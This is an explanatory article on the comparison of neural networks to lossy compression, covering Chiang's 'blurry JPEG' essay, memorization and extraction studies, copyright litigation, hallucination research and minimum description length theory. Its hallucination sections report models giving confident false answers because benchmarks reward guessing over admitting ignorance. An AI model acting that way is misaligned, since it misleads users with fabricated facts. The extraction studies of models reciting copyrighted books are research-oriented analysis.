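# The comparison of neural networks to lossy compression, and its influence on law and public debate

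## What does it mean to call a neural network a compressed copy?

Comparing a neural network to lossy compression suggests that an artificial intelligence (AI) system such as ChatGPT keeps a smaller, imperfect version of the text used to train it, much as a photo file on a phone keeps a smaller version of what the camera recorded. In a well-known 2023 version of the comparison, the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the text on the web. Lawyers have told courts that AI models contain compressed copies of their clients' work, and researchers use the word "compression" in their own technical sense. These claims are often different, and telling them apart takes some background on how the models work.

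### Weights, tokens and training

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight or parameter, and a large model has billions of these weights. To run the model, a computer turns the input into numbers, passes them through the layers using the weights, and reads off the result. Two models with the same layout but different weights can behave completely differently.

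A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the text into tokens and gives each one its number from a fixed dictionary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the dictionary a probability of coming next. For example, after the phrase "The dog barked at the", a model may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026).

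Training sets the weights. The developers' software shows the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this for as many as trillions of tokens. GenLaw's *Metaphors*, a web page from a group of computer scientists and lawyers, compares this to teaching a dog tricks with treats, although the "treat" here is only a score that the software tries to improve. The procedure does not assign each passage a storage location. A passage can change many weights, each of which can affect how the model handles many other passages, so even the people who build a model usually cannot identify the weights that hold a given piece of information. After training, the weights stay the same unless someone trains the model further.

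A program generates text by choosing a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the input and repeating. Researchers call this decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time, apart from small effects of hardware and numerical precision. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "Harry" might be followed by "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next. Most chatbots sample, which is why they can answer the same question in several ways even though their weights don't change.

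The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability that a model produces an exact passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 0.5, the model produces the passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. At 0.99 per token, it does so about 60% of the time. A model that reproduces a long passage word for word must therefore give nearly every token in it a very high probability, and researchers look for this pattern when they ask whether a text is "in" a model.

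### ZIP files and JPEGs

Lossless compression shortens data so that the original can be rebuilt exactly. A ZIP file does this by replacing repeated phrases with short references, and unzipping puts every letter back. Lossy compression saves more space by discarding detail. A JPEG encoder rewrites a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, rounds off the numbers that describe them, and compresses the rounded numbers losslessly. The loss comes from the rounding, which the format's designers chose so that it mostly removes detail people hardly notice.

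The comparison between a language model and a JPEG is imperfect, partly because their contents are recovered differently. A JPEG decoder needs only the file and rebuilds the same picture every time, apart from slight rounding differences between programs. A language model's weights are also fixed, but the model needs a prompt to produce anything, and with sampling the same prompt may reproduce a passage on one attempt and produce something else on the next. There is also no list of what the weights contain.

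The comparison is also imperfect because a model does not lose detail evenly. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor, accepts Chiang's comparison to a blurry JPEG but adds that some parts of the JPEG are much less blurry than others. A model keeps only general regularities from most of its training text, but it retains some passages word for word or nearly so, and for those the compression is close to lossless.

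### Three claims in one word

The prediction claim is that a model that predicts data well can be used to encode that data in fewer bits. Predictable text takes less information to write down, so a good predictor combined with a suitable coding scheme makes a lossless compressor, and better predictions produce shorter code. This method compresses whatever text someone feeds in. The result is a new, short file, and the weights are the tool used to create and decompress it.

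The storage claim is that the weights contain particular training works, and that these works can be recovered from them exactly or approximately. This would make the weights the compressed file.

Calling a neural network a copy is a legal claim that its weights count as a copy or reproduction of the works it was trained on. In the United States, whether they do depends on how the Copyright Act defines a copy.

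Because "compression" fits all three of these ideas, people can move from one to the next without noticing. But a model can predict data well without having stored it. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs and recordings of speech. It shrank the photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the specialized image format PNG, and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Because Chinchilla learned mainly from text, it is unlikely to have stored those photographs. It relied on a general ability to pick up the regularities in a sequence while processing it.

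The audio result looks weaker now than it did in 2023. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) compared the same method with FLAC on a wider range of recordings, and FLAC compressed nearly all of them more. On one set of wildlife recordings, the language model achieved roughly fourfold compression and FLAC achieved sixfold. The example still shows prediction without storage, because the model learned from text and could still compress sounds.

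A network's weights can store a text without being a copy of it in the legal sense. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of ChatGPT reproducing the alphabetical list of the fifty US states as it appeared in training data. The list is in the weights, but nobody owns a copyright in it, so storing it does not make the weights a copy of a protected work. The question is harder when the text is a protected novel that is very difficult to extract from the weights. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward.

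Even if a model does contain copies of the works it was trained on, training it may not infringe copyright. Three authors sued the AI company Anthropic over its use of their books. In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California assumed that each trained model kept "compressed" copies of the books, but still ruled that using the books for training was fair use, the US defense that permits some unlicensed copying. He assumed this because the authors asserted it, so the ruling is not evidence that the copies exist. The U.S. Copyright Office, in its summary *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), says only that such copies "allegedly may have been retained".

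### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

The storage claim is the one that experiments can test, and what they look for is usually called memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the most careful definition for a legal audience. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible (1) to reconstruct from the model (2) an exact or near-exact copy of (3) a substantial portion of (4) that specific piece of data.

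The definition of memorization covers reconstruction by any means, including techniques that nobody has invented yet. "Near-exact" allows small differences. For example, one image model reproduced a portrait photograph from its training data in a version that was grainier and slightly shifted, but plainly the same photograph. "Substantial portion" excludes stray phrases. The requirement of a specific piece excludes whatever the model has learned from many examples at once. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of AI-generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is easy to recognize, which may matter for copyright, but the training data contained no such picture for the model to memorize. The pictures are a case of generalization, meaning correct performance on cases that were not in the training data.

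The word "memorization" is itself a slightly unfortunate metaphor. An actor learns a script on purpose, but as Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, training involves no such intention and treats the passages that end up memorized no differently from the rest. They also warn against extending the term to an artist's style, which falls outside its technical meaning.

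Extraction is deliberately getting a model to output memorized training data. Regurgitation is any output of memorized training data, whether or not the user wanted it, so every extraction is also a regurgitation. The workshop report treats "memorization" and "regurgitation" as roughly interchangeable, but keeping the terms separate is useful. Memorization is a property of the weights and is settled by the time training ends. Extraction happens later, when somebody prompts the model, and is evidence of memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. The scrolls were too fragile to unroll, and scholars only recently began to read them with scanners and machine learning, but they had contained the writing all along.

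A successful attempt to extract a passage from a model is much more informative than a failed one. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) states that memorization is necessary for regurgitation but not sufficient. A passage can be stored in the weights and never appear in a chatbot's answers, because nobody has found the right prompt or because the company filters the answers.

When a model reproduces a text, that is evidence that its weights contain the text only if the text could not easily have come from somewhere else, such as the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann gave ChatGPT the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* to repeat, and then a parody about a diner that they had just made up. It repeated both equally well, so the exercise does not show whether its weights contain the monologue.

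Matches can also come from predictable text, which is harder to rule out. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this effect with OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data are public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data were collected, gave the model fifty tokens of each, and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which the model could not have memorized. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore correct guessing of predictable text. With fifty-token continuations the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so long matches are much stronger evidence of memorization than short ones.

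The same comparison also separates what is in the weights from what anyone could realistically get out of them. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, by scoring the text of *The Da Vinci Code* against a later book by the same author that was too recent to be in the training data. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel would almost certainly come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorized passages were so improbable that producing one would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Such passages are stored in a statistically defensible sense, but if Lemley and Cooper's forecast is right, American courts would probably not call them copies.

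The distinction matters in court because, if the weights are themselves a copy, making or downloading a model can infringe copyright even if no user ever sees a protected passage. In 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions on whether the weights are a copy.

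## How did the comparison spread in journalism and public debate?

The comparison reached a wide public on 9 February 2023, when *The New Yorker* published *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), an essay by the science fiction author and technical writer Ted Chiang. OpenAI had released ChatGPT ten weeks earlier, and most of the essay's readers had only just tried it or had not tried it at all. The essay gave them a way to think about the program that journalists and lawyers still use, often for purposes that don't fit Chiang's argument.

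### The photocopier and the file of sums

The essay begins with a photocopier error from 2013, when workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan whose three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three rooms measured 14.13. To save space, the Xerox machine grouped similar patches of the scanned page, stored one patch from each group, and printed it wherever the group occurred. The three labels were similar enough that the software kept only one. The copy was sharp, so there was no smudging to warn the workers of the error.

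Chiang then asks readers to imagine that they are about to lose the internet forever and want to keep the whole web on a private server with only 1% of the space needed. Lossless compression cannot shrink the text that far, so they write a program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those instead. The server can't provide exact quotations, because it doesn't hold the words, but it can answer questions with the gist. Chiang sees ChatGPT as much the same thing. Its approximations are harder to notice than the blur in an ordinary photograph because they come out as grammatical sentences.

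This gave him an explanation of hallucinations, the false statements that a model produces fluently and with no sign of doubt. He called them compression artifacts, like the wrong labels on the floor plan, because a program that rebuilds text after discarding 99% of the original will have to make up much of it. He also compared ChatGPT's writing to interpolation, which image software uses to fill in a missing pixel by averaging the pixels around it. When someone asks ChatGPT to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it similarly produces text that lies somewhere between the two.

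Chiang accepts in his essay that compression can lead to something like understanding. Since 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a cash prize for losslessly compressing a one-gigabyte piece of Wikipedia, on the theory that the best compression requires understanding the text. Chiang illustrates the theory with a file of a million sums. The best way to shrink it is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could rebuild every sum in the file and solve any other. But he denies that compression had led to such understanding in GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT. GPT-3 added and subtracted two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but with five digits it was right only 10% of the time, and its mistakes suggested that it was not carrying the 1. Few web pages contain a given sum such as 245 + 821, so it had not simply memorized its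 correct answers, but it had not worked out the rules of arithmetic either.

Chiang argued that ChatGPT sounded as if it understood economics because it paraphrased. Teachers take it as a sign of learning when students use their own words instead of reciting a passage by rote. If ChatGPT had answered every question with an exact quotation, people would have seen it as a slightly better search engine. This part of his argument has held up least well, because it depends on the exact text being absent.

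### The first replies

The essay spread within hours. NextDraft's newsletter item *Blurred Speech* recommended it the same day, and three days later *ChatGPT as a blurry jpeg of the web* (2023), a post on an education blog, called it one of the best descriptions of the technology. Some replies were friendly corrections. For example, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed orange juice concentrate as a better comparison in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023).

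Jeff Jarvis, who taught journalism, was less friendly in *Journalism is lossy compression*, a post on his blog. He pointed out that reporters cannot print everything they learn about an event, so they compress it into the space they have. Libraries, museums and school curricula also keep only what fits. He complained that Chiang had criticized ChatGPT for being bad at search and calculation, which are different tasks from predicting the next word, and had quoted nobody who studies such systems.

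Jarvis is right that losing detail is not necessarily a defect. Chiang had allowed for this by separating acceptable blur, where information is restated in other words, from the unacceptable kind, where things are made up. But Jarvis does not address the photocopier example. A news story that leaves out the size of a room is incomplete, but a newspaper should correct a story that gives the wrong size. And if every summary counts as lossy compression, calling ChatGPT lossy compression explains very little about it in particular.

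### What has happened to the evidence since 2023

Today's chatbots add five-digit numbers reliably, often by writing out the steps or running a short program. A similar change in counting letters gives a clue to the cause of the earlier errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered "2" or "3" each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. They explain that these models read the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. Some failures that looked like compression blur in 2023 may therefore have come from the way models read text and from having to answer immediately.

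A JPEG gets worse each time someone resaves it, so Chiang also predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep ChatGPT's output out of GPT-4's training data. He said the comparison would no longer apply if models ever wrote text as good as the text they learned from. Within weeks, the developers of a chatbot called GPT4All were training it on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and developers now routinely train models on model-written text.

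The comparison has weakened by his own test, though it hasn't failed completely. A small model that learns from a larger one's answers is still imitating a better model, as the JPEG comparison would lead one to expect. But developers also select the text, for instance by keeping only solutions that a program has checked. This checking adds information, which saving a JPEG again does not do.

### Are hallucinations compression artifacts?

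Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain hallucinations without mentioning blur. Their paper opens with an example in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts from the fact that any language model can double as a true-or-false test. Take a plausible statement, look up the probability that the model gives it, and call the statement true if the probability exceeds a cut-off. Now run this test on a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half of them falsehoods picked at random. The authors prove that

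err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_test is the share of the mixture that the test gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text, and training pushes it towards zero. The remaining terms imply that a model which cannot tell true statements from false ones will produce falsehoods at roughly twice the rate at which the test fails. The test does well on spelling, and models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, whereas birthdays do not.

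"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how often models make such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who saw that the share of things appearing once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If many people's birthdays appear only once, say in an obituary, there are probably many others whose birthdays don't appear at all. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models seldom get it wrong.

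The statistical account differs from Chiang's here. In his example, the original floor plan had the right areas and the copier lost them, but compression cannot lose a birthday that was never in the training data. The bound also holds for models of any size, so a network large enough to store every word of its training text would still produce false birthdays if it had learned to continue new text in the same manner. Kalai and colleagues note that a model would make no errors if it only recited an error-free collection of documents or always answered "I don't know". But either model would be poor at predicting text, which is the goal of the first stage of training.

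The rest of their explanation concerns a later stage, when developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant and compare versions by their scores on standard tests. Of ten popular tests that the researchers reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. Their similar shares of correct answers suggest that the two models had about the same amount of information to draw on, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many false answers.

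An experiment that holds the weights fixed is more convincing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four leading models. They then had each model answer every question twice, compare its two answers, and decline if they disagreed. GPT-5's correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, but its wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. This simple method removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, though Chiang had doubted whether anyone could keep the harmless blur and get rid of the fabrication. A JPEG decoder can't decline in this way, since it must put something in every pixel.

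Both accounts treat hallucinations as an expected result of how models work and predict that models will do well on common facts and badly on rare ones. Learning a fact that occurs once among trillions of tokens does little to improve a model's predictions, so training may leave hardly any trace of it. Limited storage probably causes some errors. Chatbots have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues accept that a neural network is less reliable for references than a database of titles.

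*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) analyzes this side of the problem mathematically. In its analysis, a model with limited memory that must separate a few random facts from a vast number of plausible falsehoods accepts many of the falsehoods. But the paper also argues that saying "compression causes errors" does not explain the kind of errors that appear. *Do You Remember?* (2026) keeps closer to Chiang and attributes hallucination in general to lossy compression followed by decompression. That seems too broad. Lost detail can explain false answers about things in the training data, but not false answers about things absent from it, or why a model gives a date when it could decline to answer.

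### From missing text to copied text

On 9 January 2026 *The Atlantic* published *AI's Memorization Crisis*, in which the journalist Alex Reisner uses the same comparison to argue nearly the opposite, that language models copy and do not learn. His main evidence is a study that researchers at Stanford and Yale had released that week. They tested models from four companies on thirteen books, and with the right prompting Anthropic's Claude produced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *The Great Gatsby*, *1984* and *Frankenstein*. In an earlier study, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced almost all of the same Harry Potter novel when prompted with "Mr. and Mrs. D".

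Reisner sets these results beside letters that AI companies sent to the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023. OpenAI wrote that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google said much the same. He argues that "learning" is a metaphor that suits the companies, and that lossy compression is the more accurate term, which many developers use themselves. (In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-model company Stability AI, had described its model as a compressed file of images.)

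The extraction results are strong evidence that some models contain almost the full text of some books, which contradicts the companies' flat denials. But they don't show that models fail to learn, since a model can recite one book and still pick up general patterns from the rest. Chiang's own example of GPT-3 answering sums that rarely appear on the web shows a weak form of such learning. Reisner describes a language model as essentially a huge database of contexts and the tokens most likely to follow them. But a model also gives probabilities for sentences nobody has written before, which a database of entered text would not contain. He also objects that models have no senses or conscious experience, but a system needs neither to work out a rule from examples.

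Chiang used the JPEG to explain why nobody can find the exact text in ChatGPT, whereas Reisner uses it to explain why researchers can. On copyright, Chiang suggested that blur might help content mills, which mass-produce web articles, avoid infringement, while Reisner says stored copies could cost the AI industry billions of dollars. If the comparison fits both a model that cannot quote and a model that recites a novel, it can't be used to determine which kind a given model is. That takes an extraction experiment, and the results vary from book to book.

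### Parrots and students

The JPEG comparison has two main alternatives in public debate. One is the "stochastic parrot", from a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, which describes a model as a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Readers who accept this comparison have reason to distrust a model's answers and to ask whose prejudices it repeats, as *Journalism is lossy compression* does when it recommends the paper to teachers, but no particular reason to think that the model stores anyone's book. The other alternative compares the model to a student who reads. Reisner quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defending a "right to learn" from books "like a human can", and a judge who compared training on books to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Readers who accept this comparison will probably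 conclude that nobody owes an author anything for training a model on a book, and that whatever the model writes afterwards is new. The JPEG comparison suggests that a model still contains the works it was trained on, as a compressed file still contains the photograph it was made from. That conclusion suits authors who sue, and critics such as the law professor Matthew Sag dispute it.

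## In what sense is training a form of compression?

Researchers who describe training as compression usually mean the prediction claim, a mathematical result that nobody seriously disputes. The arithmetic behind it also helps explain why models store some passages and not others.

### How many bits a token costs

A bit is a single 0 or 1. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how short a code can be on average. The best codes give common symbols few bits and rare symbols many, much as Morse code uses one dot for E and four signs for Q. The ideal length depends only on the symbol's probability:

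length in bits = −log₂(probability)

A token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit to encode. A token at 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits, and one at 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits. The bits add up across a passage, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and logarithms turn products into sums. Fifty tokens at 0.5 take 50 bits, while fifty at 0.99 take about 0.7 bits in total. By comparison, a file that listed each token by its number in a 100,000-entry dictionary would need about 17 bits per token.

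Developers train a language model to reduce almost exactly this code length. They do this by minimizing the loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They usually compute it with natural logarithms, so a loss of 2.0 is about 2.9 bits per token. A model with a lower loss on a text can therefore encode that text losslessly in fewer bits, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains. Delétang and colleagues conclude that developers already train language models for maximum compression, though the loss includes only the bits needed for the text, not the size of the model.

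### Arithmetic coding

A single token can't be stored on its own in 0.015 of a bit. Arithmetic coding, which several researchers developed in the 1970s, solves this problem by encoding a whole message as one number between 0 and 1, so that the tokens share bits.

Delétang and colleagues give an example with a three-letter alphabet and the message AIXI. Their model first gives A a probability of 0.45, I 0.3 and X 0.25, so the encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 in those proportions. The first letter is A, so it keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, and the encoder keeps the matching 60% of that part, from 0.09 to 0.36. After two more letters the range has shrunk to 0.322–0.341. The encoder then finds the shortest string of binary digits that marks a segment entirely inside this range, which is 0101010. This takes seven bits, while ordinary text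 storage would use 32.

In arithmetic coding, a probable letter barely shrinks the range, and a wider range takes fewer digits to specify. Rounding at the end adds less than two bits to the ideal length, regardless of the message's length.

The decoder reverses the process with the same model. It divides the line in the same way, sees that the number falls in A's part, uses the model to get the probabilities after A, and repeats this until it has the whole message. This works only if both sides compute the same probabilities. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, explain that tiny rounding differences between two machines usually ruin the decoding, because one wrong token changes the model's predictions for everything after it. They propose rounding the probabilities coarsely and sending some extra bits, so that both sides get the same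 values. *ts_zip*, a program that compresses text files with a small language model, has a similar weakness, and its developer does not promise that one version can open files made by another.

### What Delétang and colleagues measured

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tested this method on a billion bytes each of English Wikipedia, grayscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece separately. They didn't train the large models on these files. Each model's weights stayed fixed, so it had to pick up the patterns in a piece as it went along.

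Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, shrank the Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size. The general-purpose compressor gzip reached 32.3% when it could work through the whole file, and 48.1% on the same short pieces. This text result cannot separate prediction from storage, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. The photographs and speech, which Chinchilla had almost certainly not seen, are better evidence for prediction. (The paper's detailed results give 48.0% for photographs and 21.0% for speech, which is worse than the figures in its abstract but still better than PNG and FLAC.)

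No compressor can shrink all data. Random data grew slightly when compressed, and a small network trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the photographs. A predictor saves bits only on data whose patterns it has learned or can learn quickly.

Delétang and colleagues also applied the equivalence in reverse, using compressors to predict text. Any compressor can do this, because a continuation that adds little to the compressed length counts as probable. When they used gzip to continue a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords, it produced gibberish. Chinchilla wrote plausible sentences about life peers, although none of the printed samples matched the real article.

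### The weights are not the compressed file

The arithmetic coder's output for the Wikipedia text takes up about 83 megabytes, and Chinchilla's weights take up another 140 gigabytes. Decoding the output requires the weights, and the weights alone can't be used to recover the text, except for passages that the model memorized. Because the coding is lossless, decoding restores the text exactly.

If the weights count as part of the compressed output, the result is about 140 times the size of the original. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) reports that researchers disagree about whether to count them. The answer depends on how much text the weights will be used to compress. Someone who wants to send one file should count them, but spread over enough files they add almost nothing to the size of each. Delétang and colleagues estimate that a large model would have to compress terabytes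 of data before the space it saved exceeded the size of its weights. Small networks can reach that point with less data. The network that compressed photographs so poorly has 3.2 million weights, and even with those included, it compressed the billion bytes of Wikipedia to 17.7% of their original size.

Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, instead treat the weights themselves as the compressed training set and draw legal conclusions from this. Their example shows that the weights can't be a lossless version. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on more than 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3 bits per token, a lossless code for that text would need 45 trillion bits, while the weights occupy about 1.1 trillion. Most of the text must therefore be missing or present only in outline, though the weights still have plenty of room to store individual books.

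### Counting the model as well as the data

The principle of minimum description length (MDL) says how to count the model. The Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen, who had also helped to develop arithmetic coding, introduced it in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarizes it as the idea that the shortest description of some data provides the best explanation of them. The standard textbook is Peter Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* of 2007. In its simplest form, the best model is the one that minimizes

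L(model) + L(data given model)

L(model) is the number of bits needed to write down the model. L(data given model) is the number needed to write down the data with the model's help, which is the same sum of −log₂ probabilities as before.

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the trade-off with points on a graph. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point, which leaves no errors to record, but describing the curve takes many bits. A straight line takes few bits to describe but misses most of the points, so the errors must be recorded too. The shortest total description usually comes from a fairly simple curve with small errors, and this is also the curve most likely to predict new points. The same trade-off applies to Chiang's file of sums, because a calculator program is longer than any single sum but much shorter than a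 million of them. Grokking lets researchers watch small networks move from something like a list of sums to something like a calculator.

The first term is awkward in practice because its size depends on how the model is written down. Grünwald describes how Rissanen and others later avoided the problem with codes that never describe the model separately. In one version that suits neural networks well, the sender starts with an untrained network, encodes the first batch of data using its poor predictions, trains it on that batch, encodes the second batch with the slightly better network, and so on. The receiver starts from the same untrained network, decodes the first batch, trains on it in the same way, and so always has the network needed to decode the next batch. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes this procedure for language models. The compressed file contains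 the training program and the encoded batches but no weights, because the receiver rebuilds them.

This is the most literal sense in which training is compression, and it can be very efficient. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used it to compress the labels of a standard collection of handwritten digits to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their size without a model. That is only enough space for about 256 weights at 16 bits each, far fewer than such networks have. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) measured the extra bits this kind of code wastes while the network is still learning. On two collections of small photographs, networks that wasted more bits also made more errors on new pictures, with correlations above 0.9.

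### When it pays to store a passage

The MDL formula also shows when memorizing a passage saves space. Suppose a passage is 100 tokens long, and a model that wasn't trained on it needs 4 bits per token on average to encode it, or about 400 bits in total. If the model has memorized the passage and gives each token a probability of 0.99, encoding it takes only about 1.5 bits. But storing the memorized information in the model takes about 400 bits too.

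If the passage appears n times in the data, the total cost is

- without storing it: 400 × n bits
- with storing it: 400 + 1.5 × n bits

Storing a passage that appears once takes slightly more bits than not storing it. If the passage appears twice, storing it takes 403 bits instead of 800, and if it appears a hundred times, 550 instead of 40,000. A ZIP file saves space on repeated phrases in the same way.

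This meaning of "compression" is nearly the opposite of the one used in lawsuits, where a memorized book is the clearest case of a compressed copy. In MDL terms, a memorized passage that appeared once is not compressed, since the 400 bits have only moved from the data to the model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes memorization as the limiting case of zero genuine compression, in which the description grows with the size of the dataset rather than with the complexity of its patterns. That is too strong for text that recurs, because storing one copy does save bits.

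Experiments also show that repetition increases memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on data with duplicates and near-duplicates removed. *Position* (2026) adds that text a model seems to have memorized after a single appearance often turns out to be a template or common pattern. A model can encode such text in few bits even if it has never seen that particular example.

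In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) controlled how often text was repeated in the training data. They trained models of 3 billion weights from scratch on about 103 billion tokens, mostly web text. About 5% came from old books, in excerpts that they repeated between 1 and 128 times. They then gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model assigned them a probability of at least 0.1%. The 32 extractable tokens can therefore be encoded in 10 bits or less, at most about 0.3 bits each.

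The model with standard training passed this test on only about 1% of the samples, and these rarely included passages it had seen just a few times. The share rose with repetition, although each further repetition added less once a passage had already been repeated many times. Two appearances were therefore far from enough, contrary to what the formula suggests. A real network also has to learn when to produce a passage, and it doesn't store information in its weights as efficiently as an ideal code would. The threshold is probably lower for larger models. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the literature consistently finds that they memorize more and can do so after fewer repetitions.

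### Ordinary training leaves out the cost

Developers fix the number of weights in a language model before training and then minimize the loss, which corresponds to only the second term of the MDL sum. A passage that appears a hundred times counts a hundred times in the loss, so the loss reflects the benefit of storing the passage but not the 400 bits needed to store it.

Memorizing a passage is still penalized indirectly, because the weights have room for only a small part of the training text, and storing one passage leaves less room for learning everything else. Developers also often go through most of the data only about once, and a single appearance changes the weights only slightly. The MDL calculation is therefore a good guide to what large models tend to memorize, but a network with enough weights, trained for long enough on the same text, can memorize passages that appear in it only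 once.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested the effect of counting a network's own size when scoring it. They used tiny artificial languages, such as strings of correctly matched parentheses, and started from small networks that solved each task perfectly. An evolutionary search then altered the networks at random and kept the versions that scored best. For the parentheses, the perfect network took 113 bits to describe. When the score included the network's size, the search ended with a network of 113 bits that was still almost perfect. When the score counted only the fit to the training strings, with a generous cap on size, the search ended with a network of 353 bits. This network fitted the training strings better than the perfect one because it had picked up their accidental features, but its code for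 new strings was about 15% longer than the best possible.

Their networks were very small and had little data, so the result doesn't show that a large language model would improve if its developers trained it this way. The method is also hard to apply, because ordinary training nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the score, and the size of a description changes in jumps, which gives no direction to follow. The usual substitute is to penalize large weights. But as Abudy and colleagues point out, even a small weight can carry a lot of information if it is written to enough decimal places, and in principle a single weight could encode a whole library.

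### Training as lossy compression

The codes discussed so far are lossless. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is better understood as lossy compression, and explicitly distinguishes this claim from the work of Delétang and colleagues. The researchers estimated how much information the numbers computed inside a network contain about the text it has just read and about the text still to come. In OLMo 2 7B, an openly documented model, both quantities rose early in training. Later, the network kept less information about its input while retaining what helped with prediction, and it approached the theoretical limit for that trade-off.

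This is closer to a JPEG, since the network discards detail that doesn't serve its purpose. But it compresses the text passing through it at that moment. Conklin and colleagues did not measure how much of the training data remains in the weights, so their result doesn't support the storage claim. They also based their estimates mostly on single tokens, because longer stretches of text recur too rarely to count reliably. They cite earlier studies of simpler networks, which found that this kind of compression can depend on the network's design and is not always necessary for good generalization.

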